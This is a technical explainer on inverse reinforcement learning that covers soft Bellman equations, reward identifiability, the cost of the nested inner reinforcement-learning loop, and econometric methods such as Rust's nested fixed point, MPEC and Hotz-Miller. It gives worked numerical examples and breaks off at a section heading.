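# The Inner Reinforcement Learning Loop in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Its Cost and How to Avoid It

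## What inverse reinforcement learning computes and where the inner loop comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function, meaning a numerical score for each situation and action, from recordings of an agent that already behaves well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Before the inverse problem had its current name, the control theorist Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the cost function behind an optimal controller, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Ng and Russell gave the standard machine-learning statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

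Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people can often perform a task without being able to write down a reward function for it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not specify how a good driver weighs following distance against lane choice or distance from pedestrians. In an early large application, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, modeled the city as a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and inferred the trade-offs the drivers made when choosing routes. On trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

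In the usual vocabulary the taxi drivers are the expert, and their recorded sequences of states and actions are the demonstrations.

### The forward problem, and a softer version of it

The environment has S states, and in each one the agent chooses among A actions. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving to each possible next state. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. The reward r(s,a) is the score for taking action a in state s. An episode lasts H decisions, and H is called the horizon. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The forward problem is to find a good policy for a given reward.

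A strictly optimal agent makes a poor model of a person. Unless two actions tie, it picks the best one every time, so a single slip in the demonstrations has probability zero under the model. Most modern IRL therefore assumes that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, a payment for keeping its choices random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit: the model can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, and every set of demonstrations has some probability. Three equations describe such an agent, where s′ is the next state and E an average over where the agent might land:

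Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q is the soft Q-function, the future reward plus entropy bonus that the agent can expect after action a. V is the soft value, the same quantity before the agent has chosen. The first two lines together make up the soft Bellman equation, and the third is the softmax policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). The log-sum-exp in the second line is a smoothed maximum that never exceeds the true maximum by more than log A. (Many papers carry a temperature that scales the entropy bonus. Here it is 1.)

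With a finite horizon, the solver sets V to zero after the last decision and works backwards once. With an infinite horizon, it starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 it takes about 460 applications to guarantee a hundredfold reduction. Kang also proves that econometricians' models of dynamic choice, in which the randomness comes from private shocks, lead to the same equations.

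### The objective and its gradient

Now let the reward depend on adjustable parameters θ. Each θ gives a reward, each reward gives one softmax policy, and the natural question is which θ makes the demonstrations most probable. The objective is the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

To see how L changes with θ, take the log of the softmax policy and substitute the soft Bellman equation:

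log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Add this up along a trajectory with the weights γᵗ. The discounted value of each next state cancels against the −V term one step later, and all that survives is the expert's total reward minus the soft value of the starting state:

L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] − E[V(s₀)]

The first piece is easy to differentiate. For the second, differentiating the log-sum-exp gives ∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a), while ∇Q(s,a) = ∇r(s,a) + γ E[∇V(s′)]. Unrolling that recursion from the starting state yields the reward gradient summed over the trajectories that π itself would produce. So:

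∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ)]

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, ∇r is the feature vector. The gradient is then the expert's average features minus the learner's, and it is zero when the two are equal. The maximum-entropy formulation chooses, among all policies with the expert's average features, the one with the highest entropy. The reward weights are then the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match. Gleave and Toyer show that this formulation gives the same gradient when the reward is linear in its features.

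The cancellation step assumes that transitions in the demonstrations occur in their true proportions, but a finite sample from a random environment will not match those proportions exactly. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), the likelihood and feature-matching objectives coincide with unlimited data, but on a finite dataset they are guaranteed to agree only when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, a residual term makes the likelihood nonconvex in general, while the feature-matching objective stays convex for linear rewards. This convexity is a good reason to use the gradient above even when it is not exactly the gradient of the likelihood.

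The name can also mislead because it covers two methods. The 2008 method gives each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is exact when transitions are deterministic. In a random environment, the same formula lets the modelled agent behave as if it could influence chance outcomes in its favour. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. The later "causal" version, derived here, conditions each choice only on what the agent knows at the time.

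### Where the inner loop comes from

The two terms of the gradient have very different prices. The expert's term needs only the stored demonstrations, and for a linear reward it is a fixed vector that the program computes once. The second term is an average over the behaviour of the policy that is soft-optimal for the current θ. Nobody has that policy until someone solves the forward problem, and every change to θ makes the old solution out of date. Hence the nested algorithm:

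```
choose starting parameters θ
repeat for N rounds:
    solve the soft Bellman equation for the current reward    (inner loop)
    run the resulting policy to get its average reward gradient
    θ ← θ + α × (expert average − learner average)            (outer loop)
```

Here α is a step size. Ziebart and colleagues' inner loop uses a backward pass to compute action probabilities and a forward pass to compute the state distribution, meaning how often the policy visits each state. For speed, they restricted the taxi model to a smaller class of reasonably good paths, even though the road map was known. Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm also alternates between an outer and an inner step, but its outer step looks for a reward on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then calls a reinforcement learning solver to find a new optimal policy. *Principles of Robot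 Autonomy* (2026) still describes most IRL algorithms as an iteration between two coupled steps.

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) describe the inner loop's computational burden as manageable when the states fit in a table but potentially prohibitive in high-dimensional environments.

### Two rounds by hand

This example has three states in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and two actions, "stay" and "advance". Advancing moves the agent one state up, except in state 3, where both actions leave it in place. Every episode starts in state 1 and lasts three decisions, with γ = 1. The reward is θ for each decision made in state 3 and zero elsewhere, so the agent earns it only by advancing with its first two decisions. Eight of ten demonstrations do this, so the expert makes an average of 0.8 decisions in state 3 per episode.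 Learning starts from θ = 0 with a step size of 2.

The solver starts at the third decision, where Q equals the reward because no decisions follow. With two equally good actions, V is the reward plus log 2 (about 0.693). The solver uses these values to compute those at the second decision, then uses the second decision's values to compute those at the first.

| | Round 1 (θ = 0) | Round 2 (θ = 1.1) |
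|---|---|---|
| Third decision: V in states 1, 2, 3 | 0.693, 0.693, 0.693 | 0.693, 0.693, 1.793 |
| Second decision: V in states 1, 2 | 1.386, 1.386 | 1.386, 2.080 |
| First decision: V in state 1 | 2.079 | 2.486 |
| Chance of advancing from 1, first decision | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Chance of advancing from 2, second decision | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Learner's average in state 3 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Gradient (0.8 minus the line above) | 0.550 | 0.300 |
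| New θ | 1.1 | 1.7 |

As a check, at the second decision of round 2, staying in state 2 has a Q of 0.693 and advancing has a Q of 1.793. V is therefore log(e^0.693 + e^1.793) = 2.080, and the probability of advancing is e^(1.793 − 2.080) = 0.750.

A third solve, at θ = 1.7, gives the learner an average of 0.646. The gradient reaches zero at θ = log 12, about 2.48, where the learner's average is exactly 0.8. Over the three solves, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration rises from −2.08 to −1.61 to −1.47, and its maximum is −1.41.

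The update changed only the reward in state 3, but the policy changed in state 1, two decisions earlier, because the values of earlier decisions depend on later rewards. The solver therefore can't just update the values for state 3, and in general it has to recompute the whole table. This table has only 18 Q-values (three states, two actions, three decisions), so recomputing it takes almost no time. With a robot arm and a neural network, the same line of the algorithm requires a full training run.

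### Many rewards, one behaviour

The loop above ends with a reward that reproduces the expert's average, but that reward is not necessarily the expert's own.

With θ still at log 12, the first reward gives log 12 for arriving in state 3. A different reward gives log 12 for choosing "advance" in state 2 at the second decision and nothing for being in state 3. Because every attempt to advance succeeds, both rewards produce the same soft Q-values at the second decision and therefore the same policy, in which the agent advances from state 2 with probability 12/13, or 0.923. This means we can't tell the two rewards apart using demonstrations from this environment, however many we have.

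Cao and colleagues characterise the whole family. Pick any function v of the state whatsoever. Then the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

has π as its softmax policy and v as its soft value. A count of unknowns makes this plausible: a reward table has S × A entries, the policy pins down S × (A − 1) numbers, and S remain free. The term in v is known as potential shaping. It raises the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it.

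Other assumptions change how much freedom remains. If the expert were strictly optimal, with no entropy bonus, then a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour at all. The soft model escapes that embarrassment, because with zero reward the agent in the example just flips a coin. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the ambiguity grows. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that one can then shift reward among the possible next states as long as the average stays put, and that demonstrations reveal nothing about transitions the expert could never reach. Restrictions work the other way. Requiring the same reward at all three decisions would exclude the pay-for-the-attempt reward in the example, and Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which a restriction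 of this kind settles the matter. (Theorists call the set of all rewards that make the expert optimal the feasible reward set.)

### A policy to imitate with, or a reward to reuse

Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on what the user wants. The two rewards produce the same behavior on the original ground, but not if the ground between states 2 and 3 becomes slippery, so that half the attempts to advance from state 2 fail. At the second decision, an agent rewarded for arriving now tries to advance from state 2 with probability 0.776, while an agent rewarded for the attempt still does so with probability 0.923.

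Someone who only needs a policy for the original environment can ignore all this. Abbeel and Ng's argument assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If the learner's average features are within ε of the expert's, then its return under the true reward is also within ε of the expert's, whatever those weights are. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward.

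Behavioural cloning is also worth considering for a user with this goal. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning and needs no environment interaction. If v is zero in the formula above, the reward is log π, so learning the reward amounts to learning the policy directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximum-entropy IRL over rewards of this form is equivalent to maximum-likelihood cloning, even on finite data. Anything IRL adds must therefore come from restricting the reward, for example to a short list of features, combined with knowledge of the dynamics.

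Reusing the reward on a new robot or a changed road network, or predicting what the expert would do if the rules changed, takes more than a good match. For small changes, one expert in one environment can sometimes be enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for transfer to nearby dynamics. Larger changes usually call for demonstrations from a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant. In the example, a few demonstrations on slippery ground would be enough.

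Such demonstrations cost money. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose the environment in which the expert performs next. In their experiments, this produced a reward that transferred as well as the baselines' rewards, with up to five times fewer demonstrations. Their guarantees assume that the reward is linear in known features. But Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards depend on the next state, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any expected value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

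Whether a user needs the reward or only the policy also affects which ways of avoiding the inner loop are suitable. Zeng and colleagues argue that two popular methods that avoid it, SQIL and IQ-Learn, gain their speed by estimating the policy well and the reward less accurately. They were introducing a rival method, so their criticism needs checking against the evidence, but a less accurate reward matters little to a user who needs only the policy.

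## Estimating the cost of the inner loop

The running time of a nested IRL method is the number of outer updates, N, multiplied by the time one forward solve takes. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nested loops, which run a full reinforcement learning procedure at every reward update, from single loops, which make only one or a few policy improvements. The estimate below is for nested loops. Depending on the problem, the running time can be six seconds or more than a year, so it is best to estimate it before writing any code.

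N is the harder factor to estimate. In the three-state example, the gradient roughly halved each round, from 0.55 to 0.30 to 0.154. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take about seven rounds. Rewards with many overlapping features usually need far more. The best way to estimate N is a pilot run on a smaller version of the problem. The figures here assume N = 200.

### When the states fit in a table

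In soft value iteration, one application of the soft Bellman equation to the whole table is a sweep. For each of the S × A state-action pairs, the solver averages over the states that the action might lead to. If there are B of those, a sweep takes about S × A × B operations. With the error shrinking by a factor of γ per sweep, cutting it to a fraction ε of its starting size takes about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) sweeps. Altogether:

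total ≈ N × S × A × B × log(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

For S = 10,000, A = 4, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, each solve takes ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) = 6.91/0.01 = 691 sweeps.

| Possible next states per action (B) | Operations per sweep | One solve | 200 solves | Time at a billion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (deterministic) | 40,000 | 28 million | 5.5 billion | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 200,000 | 138 million | 28 billion | 28 seconds |
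| 10,000 (any state can follow any other) | 400 million | 276 billion | 55 trillion | 15 hours |

The forward pass that computes the state distribution follows the same transitions for about as many steps, so it is safest to double the table's figures.

Operation counts don't account for how slow the code is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) reports about 300 seconds per round for maximum-entropy IRL on a 128 × 128 grid, where the formula with a discount of 0.99 would predict well under one second. Timing a single sweep in one's own code and multiplying by the expected number of sweeps avoids this kind of underestimate.

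Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes every solve ten times longer. The usual remedy is policy iteration, which alternates between computing the exact value of the current policy and improving the policy. This amounts to solving the Bellman equation by Newton's method. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that policy iteration needs only a few steps even when γ is close to 1, but each step solves a linear system with S unknowns, which takes about S³ operations. With 10,000 states, that is a trillion operations per step, over three times as many as the entire 691-sweep solve in the table's last row. With 500 states, dense transitions and five steps of policy iteration, the two methods need roughly the same number of operations at γ = 0.99, and policy iteration needs about a tenth as many as sweeping at γ = 0.999.

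The number of state variables ultimately makes the table impractical. A grid of 100 points in each of two dimensions has ten thousand states. A robot arm with three joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so the same grid has 100⁶ states, or a trillion. Better solvers can't avoid this growth in general. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result that the worst-case computation for any algorithm grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

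### Reusing the last solution

The 691 sweeps shrink the solver's initial error by a factor of a thousand, but that error can be large if the solver starts from a table of zeros. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the soft Q-values in this example can be as high as 237, and reducing an error of 237 to 0.001 takes about 1,230 sweeps.

Warm starting means beginning each solve from the previous round's Q-values. If the outer update changes each entry of the reward by at most Δ, the first sweep with the new Bellman equation moves the old solution by at most Δ, the second sweep moves the result by at most γΔ, the third by at most γ²Δ, and so on. These changes add up to at most Δ/(1 − γ), so the old solution is at most that far from the new one (plus the small error left over from the last solve).

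| Starting point | Largest starting error | Sweeps to reach 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 237 | 1,230 |
| Last solution, reward changed by up to 0.01 | 1 | 690 |
| Last solution, reward changed by up to 0.001 | 0.1 | 460 |
| Last solution, reward changed by up to 0.0001 | 0.01 | 230 |

Each tenfold cut in the reward change saves another 230 sweeps. The saving grows as the outer loop's steps shrink, but only logarithmically. A warm start might cut fifteen hours of computation by a half or four-fifths, but it won't reduce it to a minute.

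A better stopping rule can save about as much. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant to every value leaves the policy unchanged. Much of the slow convergence near γ = 1 is in that constant, which does not affect the gradient. A solver that checks only whether the differences between values have converged can often stop much earlier, particularly when the agent's state soon depends little on where it started.

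### When the learner has to explore

Without a table of transitions, the learner has to try actions and observe the results. The measure of work is then the number of environment interactions per solve, which depends on how long the learner takes to come across whatever earns reward under the current reward function.

The simplest way to estimate how many interactions the inner loop will need is to write one plausible reward by hand, run the reinforcement learning algorithm on it once, and multiply the number of interactions by N, the number of rounds. If one run takes 5 million interactions, 200 rounds take a billion. That is about 28 hours in a simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second, or about 19 months on a physical robot at 20 steps per second. Even toy problems can be slow. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports about 510 seconds per outer iteration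 for a maximum-likelihood baseline on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task.

A single solve can require a very large number of interactions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree to prove that, with the standard nested algorithms, there are problems where the learner needs on the order of A^H interactions to return a policy whose value differs from the expert's by at most half the maximum value.

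The agent starts at the root, and each action takes it down a different branch. Branches never rejoin, so with A = 2 and H = 20, the agent turns left or right twenty times and ends at one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. The expert always turns left. Every reward available to the outer loop is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere. A deterministic policy therefore has a value of either 1 or 0, and the agent must find the rewarded leaf to get within half of the expert's value.

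The program proposed the reward, so it can identify the rewarded leaf, but it doesn't have the sequence of turns that leads there. Every wrong leaf returns zero, regardless of how close the learner was. Each episode tests one leaf and takes 20 interactions, so a search that never repeats a leaf takes about 10.5 million interactions on average and 21 million at worst. With a horizon of 40, the average is 22 trillion.

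Then the outer loop picks another leaf. Swamy and colleagues' proof treats each round as a new reinforcement learning problem, so 200 rounds at H = 20 would take about 2.1 billion interactions. Warm starting the policy doesn't help, because the path to one leaf gives no information about the path to another. But a learner that kept a map of the tree from the first round could look up the path to every later leaf, so the factor of N comes from the algorithm discarding that information, not from the problem itself. The first round would still take exponentially many interactions.

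### Turning an easy problem into a hard one

Swamy and colleagues draw a more general criticism from this, that nested IRL reduces an easier problem to a harder one. Computer scientists often reduce a problem by converting it into a form that an existing algorithm can handle, which makes sense when the new problem is no harder than the old one. Nested IRL starts with imitation, where someone has already supplied good behaviour, and converts it into reinforcement learning, where the learner has to discover good behaviour from scratch. It then has to solve the reinforcement learning problem N times.

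The complaint is clearly right in the tree example. A single demonstration consists of twenty left turns, which behavioural cloning can copy without any interaction. Nested IRL has the same demonstration but still searches a million leaves.

But some of IRL's extra work has benefits that cloning lacks. Swamy and colleagues themselves credit IRL with learning rewards that carry over to new problems. They also credit it with policies that are less prone to compounding error because they have trained in the environment. Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes as they carry the learner into unfamiliar states.

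The tree is also a rather special worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove a nearly identical bound for ordinary reinforcement learning in deterministic environments, about H × A^H/2 interactions for an even chance of success. To check how often practice is like this, they built complete transition tables for 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid mazes, some with tens of millions of states. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of them.

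An action can be scored by the average reward that follows if the agent takes it and then moves at random for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest score is optimal. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. The proposed explanation is that, where this property holds, the results of random moves are enough to identify the best action, so the learner doesn't have to search through whole sequences of actions.

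The property also holds in the tree. If the left-most leaf holds the reward, turning left at the root scores an average of 1/524,288 and turning right scores zero. But the learner would need hundreds of thousands of random episodes to notice the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of difficulty, the effective horizon, therefore combines how many steps the learner must look ahead with how many random episodes it needs to tell the actions apart. It predicted how much training PPO needed better than earlier bounds did, and a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the analysis to environments with chance.

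This evidence is only partly reassuring, because PPO still failed in 60 environments and people designed the benchmark rewards, whereas in IRL the outer loop sets the reward. A weighted sum of features such as speed and lane position gives the learner feedback at nearly every step. A neural network that has learned to reward only a few states seen in the demonstrations can be much closer to the case of a single rewarded leaf. A trial solve on a hand-written reward may therefore underestimate how hard the inner loop will be, so it is sensible to repeat it with one or two rewards from a pilot run.

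Some problems also have a structure that makes the inner solve easy, as small tabular problems do. For deterministic transitions, Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound of S × A × H interactions for R-MAX, an algorithm that deliberately seeks out untried actions. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions and a horizon of 20, the bound is 8,000 interactions, compared with a worst case of 11 trillion for the same A and H. The grid is easier because many paths pass through the same squares, so what the learner finds out on one path helps on many others.

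Planners can also reduce the computation the inner loop needs, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. If the program knows the tree's layout, it can start at the leaf with the reward and work back to the root in 20 steps. Route planners use similar knowledge of road networks. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies IRL to hundreds of millions of states. Its central observation is a trade-off between planners that return a single best route with little computation and stochastic policies that are more robust but need more computation. Users can choose a point between the two by setting the algorithm's planning horizon.

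In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost function is quadratic. Solving a matrix equation gives the best controller, and the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables instead of exponentially. The inverse problem can also become easy. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) fits a regression to the data, then recovers the cost function in a single convex program, without repeated forward solves.

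The objection to the inner loop is therefore strongest when the user can only sample the environment, the horizon is long, and rewards are sparse. For a user with a road map or a linear model, the plain nested loop may be fast enough.

### Four facts to establish first

If the transition probabilities are available, the inner loop needs no exploration and can use the table arithmetic or a planner. Methods that do the computationally heavy part of the solve only once, or that treat the Bellman equation as a constraint, also become possible. A simulator may return a next state without revealing the probabilities behind it. Those probabilities can be estimated from data, but Kang warns that errors in the estimate propagate through the whole solution.

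If the simulator can start from any chosen state, the learner can begin its episodes in states that the expert visited. Swamy and colleagues prove that the interactions needed per round then grow only polynomially with the horizon. They say that many simulators, perhaps most, allow such resets, but it is unclear how to do them in the real world. Restarting an episode from the beginning is not enough. Without resets to chosen states, the user has to look for other ways to reduce exploration.

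In some applications, the learner can't interact with the real environment. A hospital with treatment records, for example, can't let a half-trained policy experiment on patients. This rules out every method that runs the learner in the real environment between reward updates, however few steps it takes, and leaves behavioural cloning and offline methods, which work from a fixed dataset. The learner could instead interact with a simulator fitted to the records, but the simulator would have errors from the fit.

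If the reward doesn't need to transfer to new environments, behavioral cloning is the baseline to beat, and methods that learn a Q-function instead of a reward are also candidates. Swamy and colleagues object that a Q-function mixes in the environment's dynamics, so it isn't clear that these methods would recover a consistent reward from demonstrations gathered under different dynamics. If the reward does need to transfer, the compute estimate should also include at least one forward solve per new environment to turn the reward into a policy there.

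## Known dynamics: solving once or treating optimality as a constraint

The inner loop appeared in economics in 1987, thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper. John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses, weighed the price of a new engine against the trouble of running an old one. The transition probabilities were easy to estimate because the maintenance records showed how quickly the buses added mileage. To find the reward parameters, Rust's program tried some values, solved the Bellman equation for them, computed the likelihood of the recorded decisions, and repeated the process with new values. Economists call this the nested fixed-point algorithm because the value function is a fixed point of the Bellman equation and the program recomputes it within each evaluation of the likelihood.

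Maximum-entropy IRL has the same loop, with the same model inside it. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can therefore use the methods economists have since found for avoiding the loop.

### Why the two models are one

In Rust's model, every action a carries an extra private payoff εₐ at each decision, which the agent sees but the researcher doesn't. For example, an engine might sound wrong, or a spare might already be in the workshop. The agent deterministically picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + εₐ. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models. Rust assumed that the private payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, shifted to have an average of zero. Before the shift, the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

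The Gumbel curve is convenient because the largest of several Gumbel draws follows the same curve. The chance that every Q(s,a) + εₐ falls below x is the product of the separate chances:

Πₐ exp(−e^(Q(s,a) − x)) = exp(−e^(−x) × Σₐ e^(Q(s,a)))

The right-hand side is the original curve shifted by log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Before the agent sees the private payoffs, the expected value of its best action is therefore log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft value V(s). A standard integral shows that action a is best with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which is the softmax policy. Kang's proof that the two models coincide uses these two facts and requires the private payoffs to have mean zero and the scale that matches an entropy bonus of weight 1.

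In round 2 of the three-state example, advancing from state 2 was worth 1.1 more than staying, and the agent advanced 75% of the time. In Rust's interpretation, the agent stays only when its private payoff for staying exceeds its private payoff for advancing by more than 1.1. Both payoffs are Gumbel draws, so this happens 25% of the time.

No number of demonstrations can distinguish the two readings. Rawat and Rust find the economists' version more natural, since it isn't clear why people would care how random their own choices are. That version also makes explicit the assumption that the private payoffs are drawn anew at every decision. A taxi driver who avoids one bridge every day, for a reason missing from the data, violates this assumption, and both versions fit this driver equally badly.

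### Making the Bellman equation a constraint

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, stopped solving for the value function separately. They treat the table of values V as a set of unknowns alongside the reward parameters θ and give everything to a general-purpose optimiser:

maximise over θ and V: the sum of log π(a|s) over the demonstrations

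subject to: V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) in every state

Here Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] as before, and π is the softmax of Q. With K reward parameters, there are K + S unknowns and S constraints. Wherever the constraints hold, V is the soft value for θ, so the likelihood equals the nested algorithm's and the best θ is the same. But the constraints need not hold until the final iteration, as Zhang (2014) notes in lecture slides on the paper. The optimiser can therefore improve θ while V is still wrong for it, whereas the nested algorithm computes V to high precision even for values of θ it later discards.

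econirl's *MPEC*, a documentation page for a Python package, sets out the steps. (The initials stand for mathematical programming with equilibrium constraints.) The program solves the Bellman equation once, for the starting θ. At every later step it computes Q and π from the current V, measures the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and moves θ and V together. It stops when the gap has closed and no small move improves the likelihood. The page warns users to inspect the final gap, since a high likelihood with a large gap is not a solution. With V free to take any value, an optimiser can match the choices using values that the reward doesn't generate.

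Su and Judd found this up to a thousand times faster than the nested algorithm on simulated versions of the bus problem, but that advantage did not last. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015), in a comment on *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, pointed out that the nested solver in the comparison used plain sweeps of the Bellman equation, while Rust's 1987 program had switched to Newton steps partway through. Rust's solver starts with sweeps and measures how fast the changes in the values shrink. Once each sweep shrinks them by a factor of almost exactly γ, the remaining error is close to a constant added to every value, and one Newton step removes a constant. At γ = 0.995, the plain version needed nearly 750,000 sweeps per estimate, while Rust's needed about 145 sweeps and 55 Newton steps.

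| 175 states | Constrained program | Nested algorithm with Newton steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time per estimate, 6,000 observations | 0.05 to 0.08 seconds | 0.07 to 0.08 seconds |
| Runs that converged at γ = 0.995 | 1,206 of 1,250 | 1,250 of 1,250 |
| Time per estimate, 1 million observations (fitted line) | 15.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Rust co-wrote the comment and had a stake in the outcome, but he and his co-authors ran the constrained method with Su and Judd's own code. The comment attributes the gap in the last row to the constrained optimiser going through the whole dataset each time it computes derivatives. With a small table of states and actions, this seems avoidable, because the likelihood depends only on how often the expert took each action in each state, so S × A counts could replace a million records.

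Iskhakov and colleagues still recommend the constrained program to people who would rather not write a special-purpose solver. It scales poorly to large state spaces because it needs a variable and a constraint for every state, and a separate set of these for every time step if the horizon is finite. According to econirl, every state should also appear in the data, and the constraints can become numerically fragile as γ approaches 1.

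As this episode shows, a thousandfold speedup over the nested loop may be due only to a slow inner solver in the baseline.

### Reading Q-differences off the data

Hotz and Miller's method, published in 1993, works backwards from the choices. Take the log of the softmax policy for two actions a and b in the same state and subtract. V(s) cancels:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The left-hand side depends only on the conditional choice probabilities, which are the frequencies with which the expert takes each action in each state. So the demonstrations give every difference between Q-values within a state without any solving. They don't give the level of Q in each state, and these levels are the S numbers that potential shaping leaves free.

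The anchor-action assumption fixes the level. In every state there must be one action b whose reward the researcher already knows, and the usual choice is to call that reward zero. Then Q(s,b) = γ E[V(s′)], with the average taken over where b leads. The softmax policy also requires V(s) = Q(s,b) − log π(b|s). Putting the two together:

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, b] − log π(b|s)

The unknown reward and the log-sum-exp no longer appear. This leaves one linear equation per state, and the program solves them all once.

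Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses whether to keep or replace a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine that is kept has a 50% chance of being worn at the next decision, and a worn machine stays worn until it is replaced. Replacing always gives a good machine at the next decision. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert replaces good machines 10% of the time and worn ones 80% of the time. Replacing is the anchor action, with its reward set to zero.

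| | Good | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping, of replacing | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Q(keep) − Q(replace) | log 9 = 2.197 | log 0.25 = −1.386 |
| V | 23.026 | 20.946 |
| Q(replace) | 20.723 | 20.723 |
| Q(keep) | 22.920 | 19.337 |
| Reward for keeping | 3.133 | 0.485 |

For a good machine, the linear equation is V = 0.9V − log 0.1, so V = 23.026. For a worn machine, V = 0.9 × 23.026 − log 0.8 = 20.946. The last row is Q(keep) minus the discounted expected value of the next state, which for a good machine is 22.920 − 0.9 × (23.026 + 20.946)/2 = 3.133.

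Keeping a worn machine gives a slightly higher immediate reward than replacing it, but the expert still replaces it four times in five in order to have a good machine afterwards.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that rules out no preferences. That is right for explaining the demonstrations, but the anchor can affect predictions about a changed environment. If replacing costs the same in both states, ignoring that cost shifts every reward by the same constant and leaves the predictions unchanged. But suppose replacing a worn machine costs 1 more than replacing a good one. The true rewards for keeping are then 3.583 and 0.385, and they produce the same choices as the rewards in the table. If half of all replacement machines now arrive already worn, the reward with the zero anchor predicts that the expert will replace 68% of worn machines, while the true reward predicts 62%. A user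 who plans to transfer the reward therefore needs a reason to believe the anchor is correct.

The calculation also depends heavily on rare events. If the 10% came from 2 replacements in 20 decisions, one fewer replacement would have made it 5%. V for a good machine would rise from 23.0 to 30.0, and the rewards for keeping would become 4.19 and 1.11. The reward for keeping a worn machine would more than double, even though the data on worn machines is unchanged. With no replacements, the formula would take the log of zero, which is undefined.

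### One matrix inversion in place of N solves

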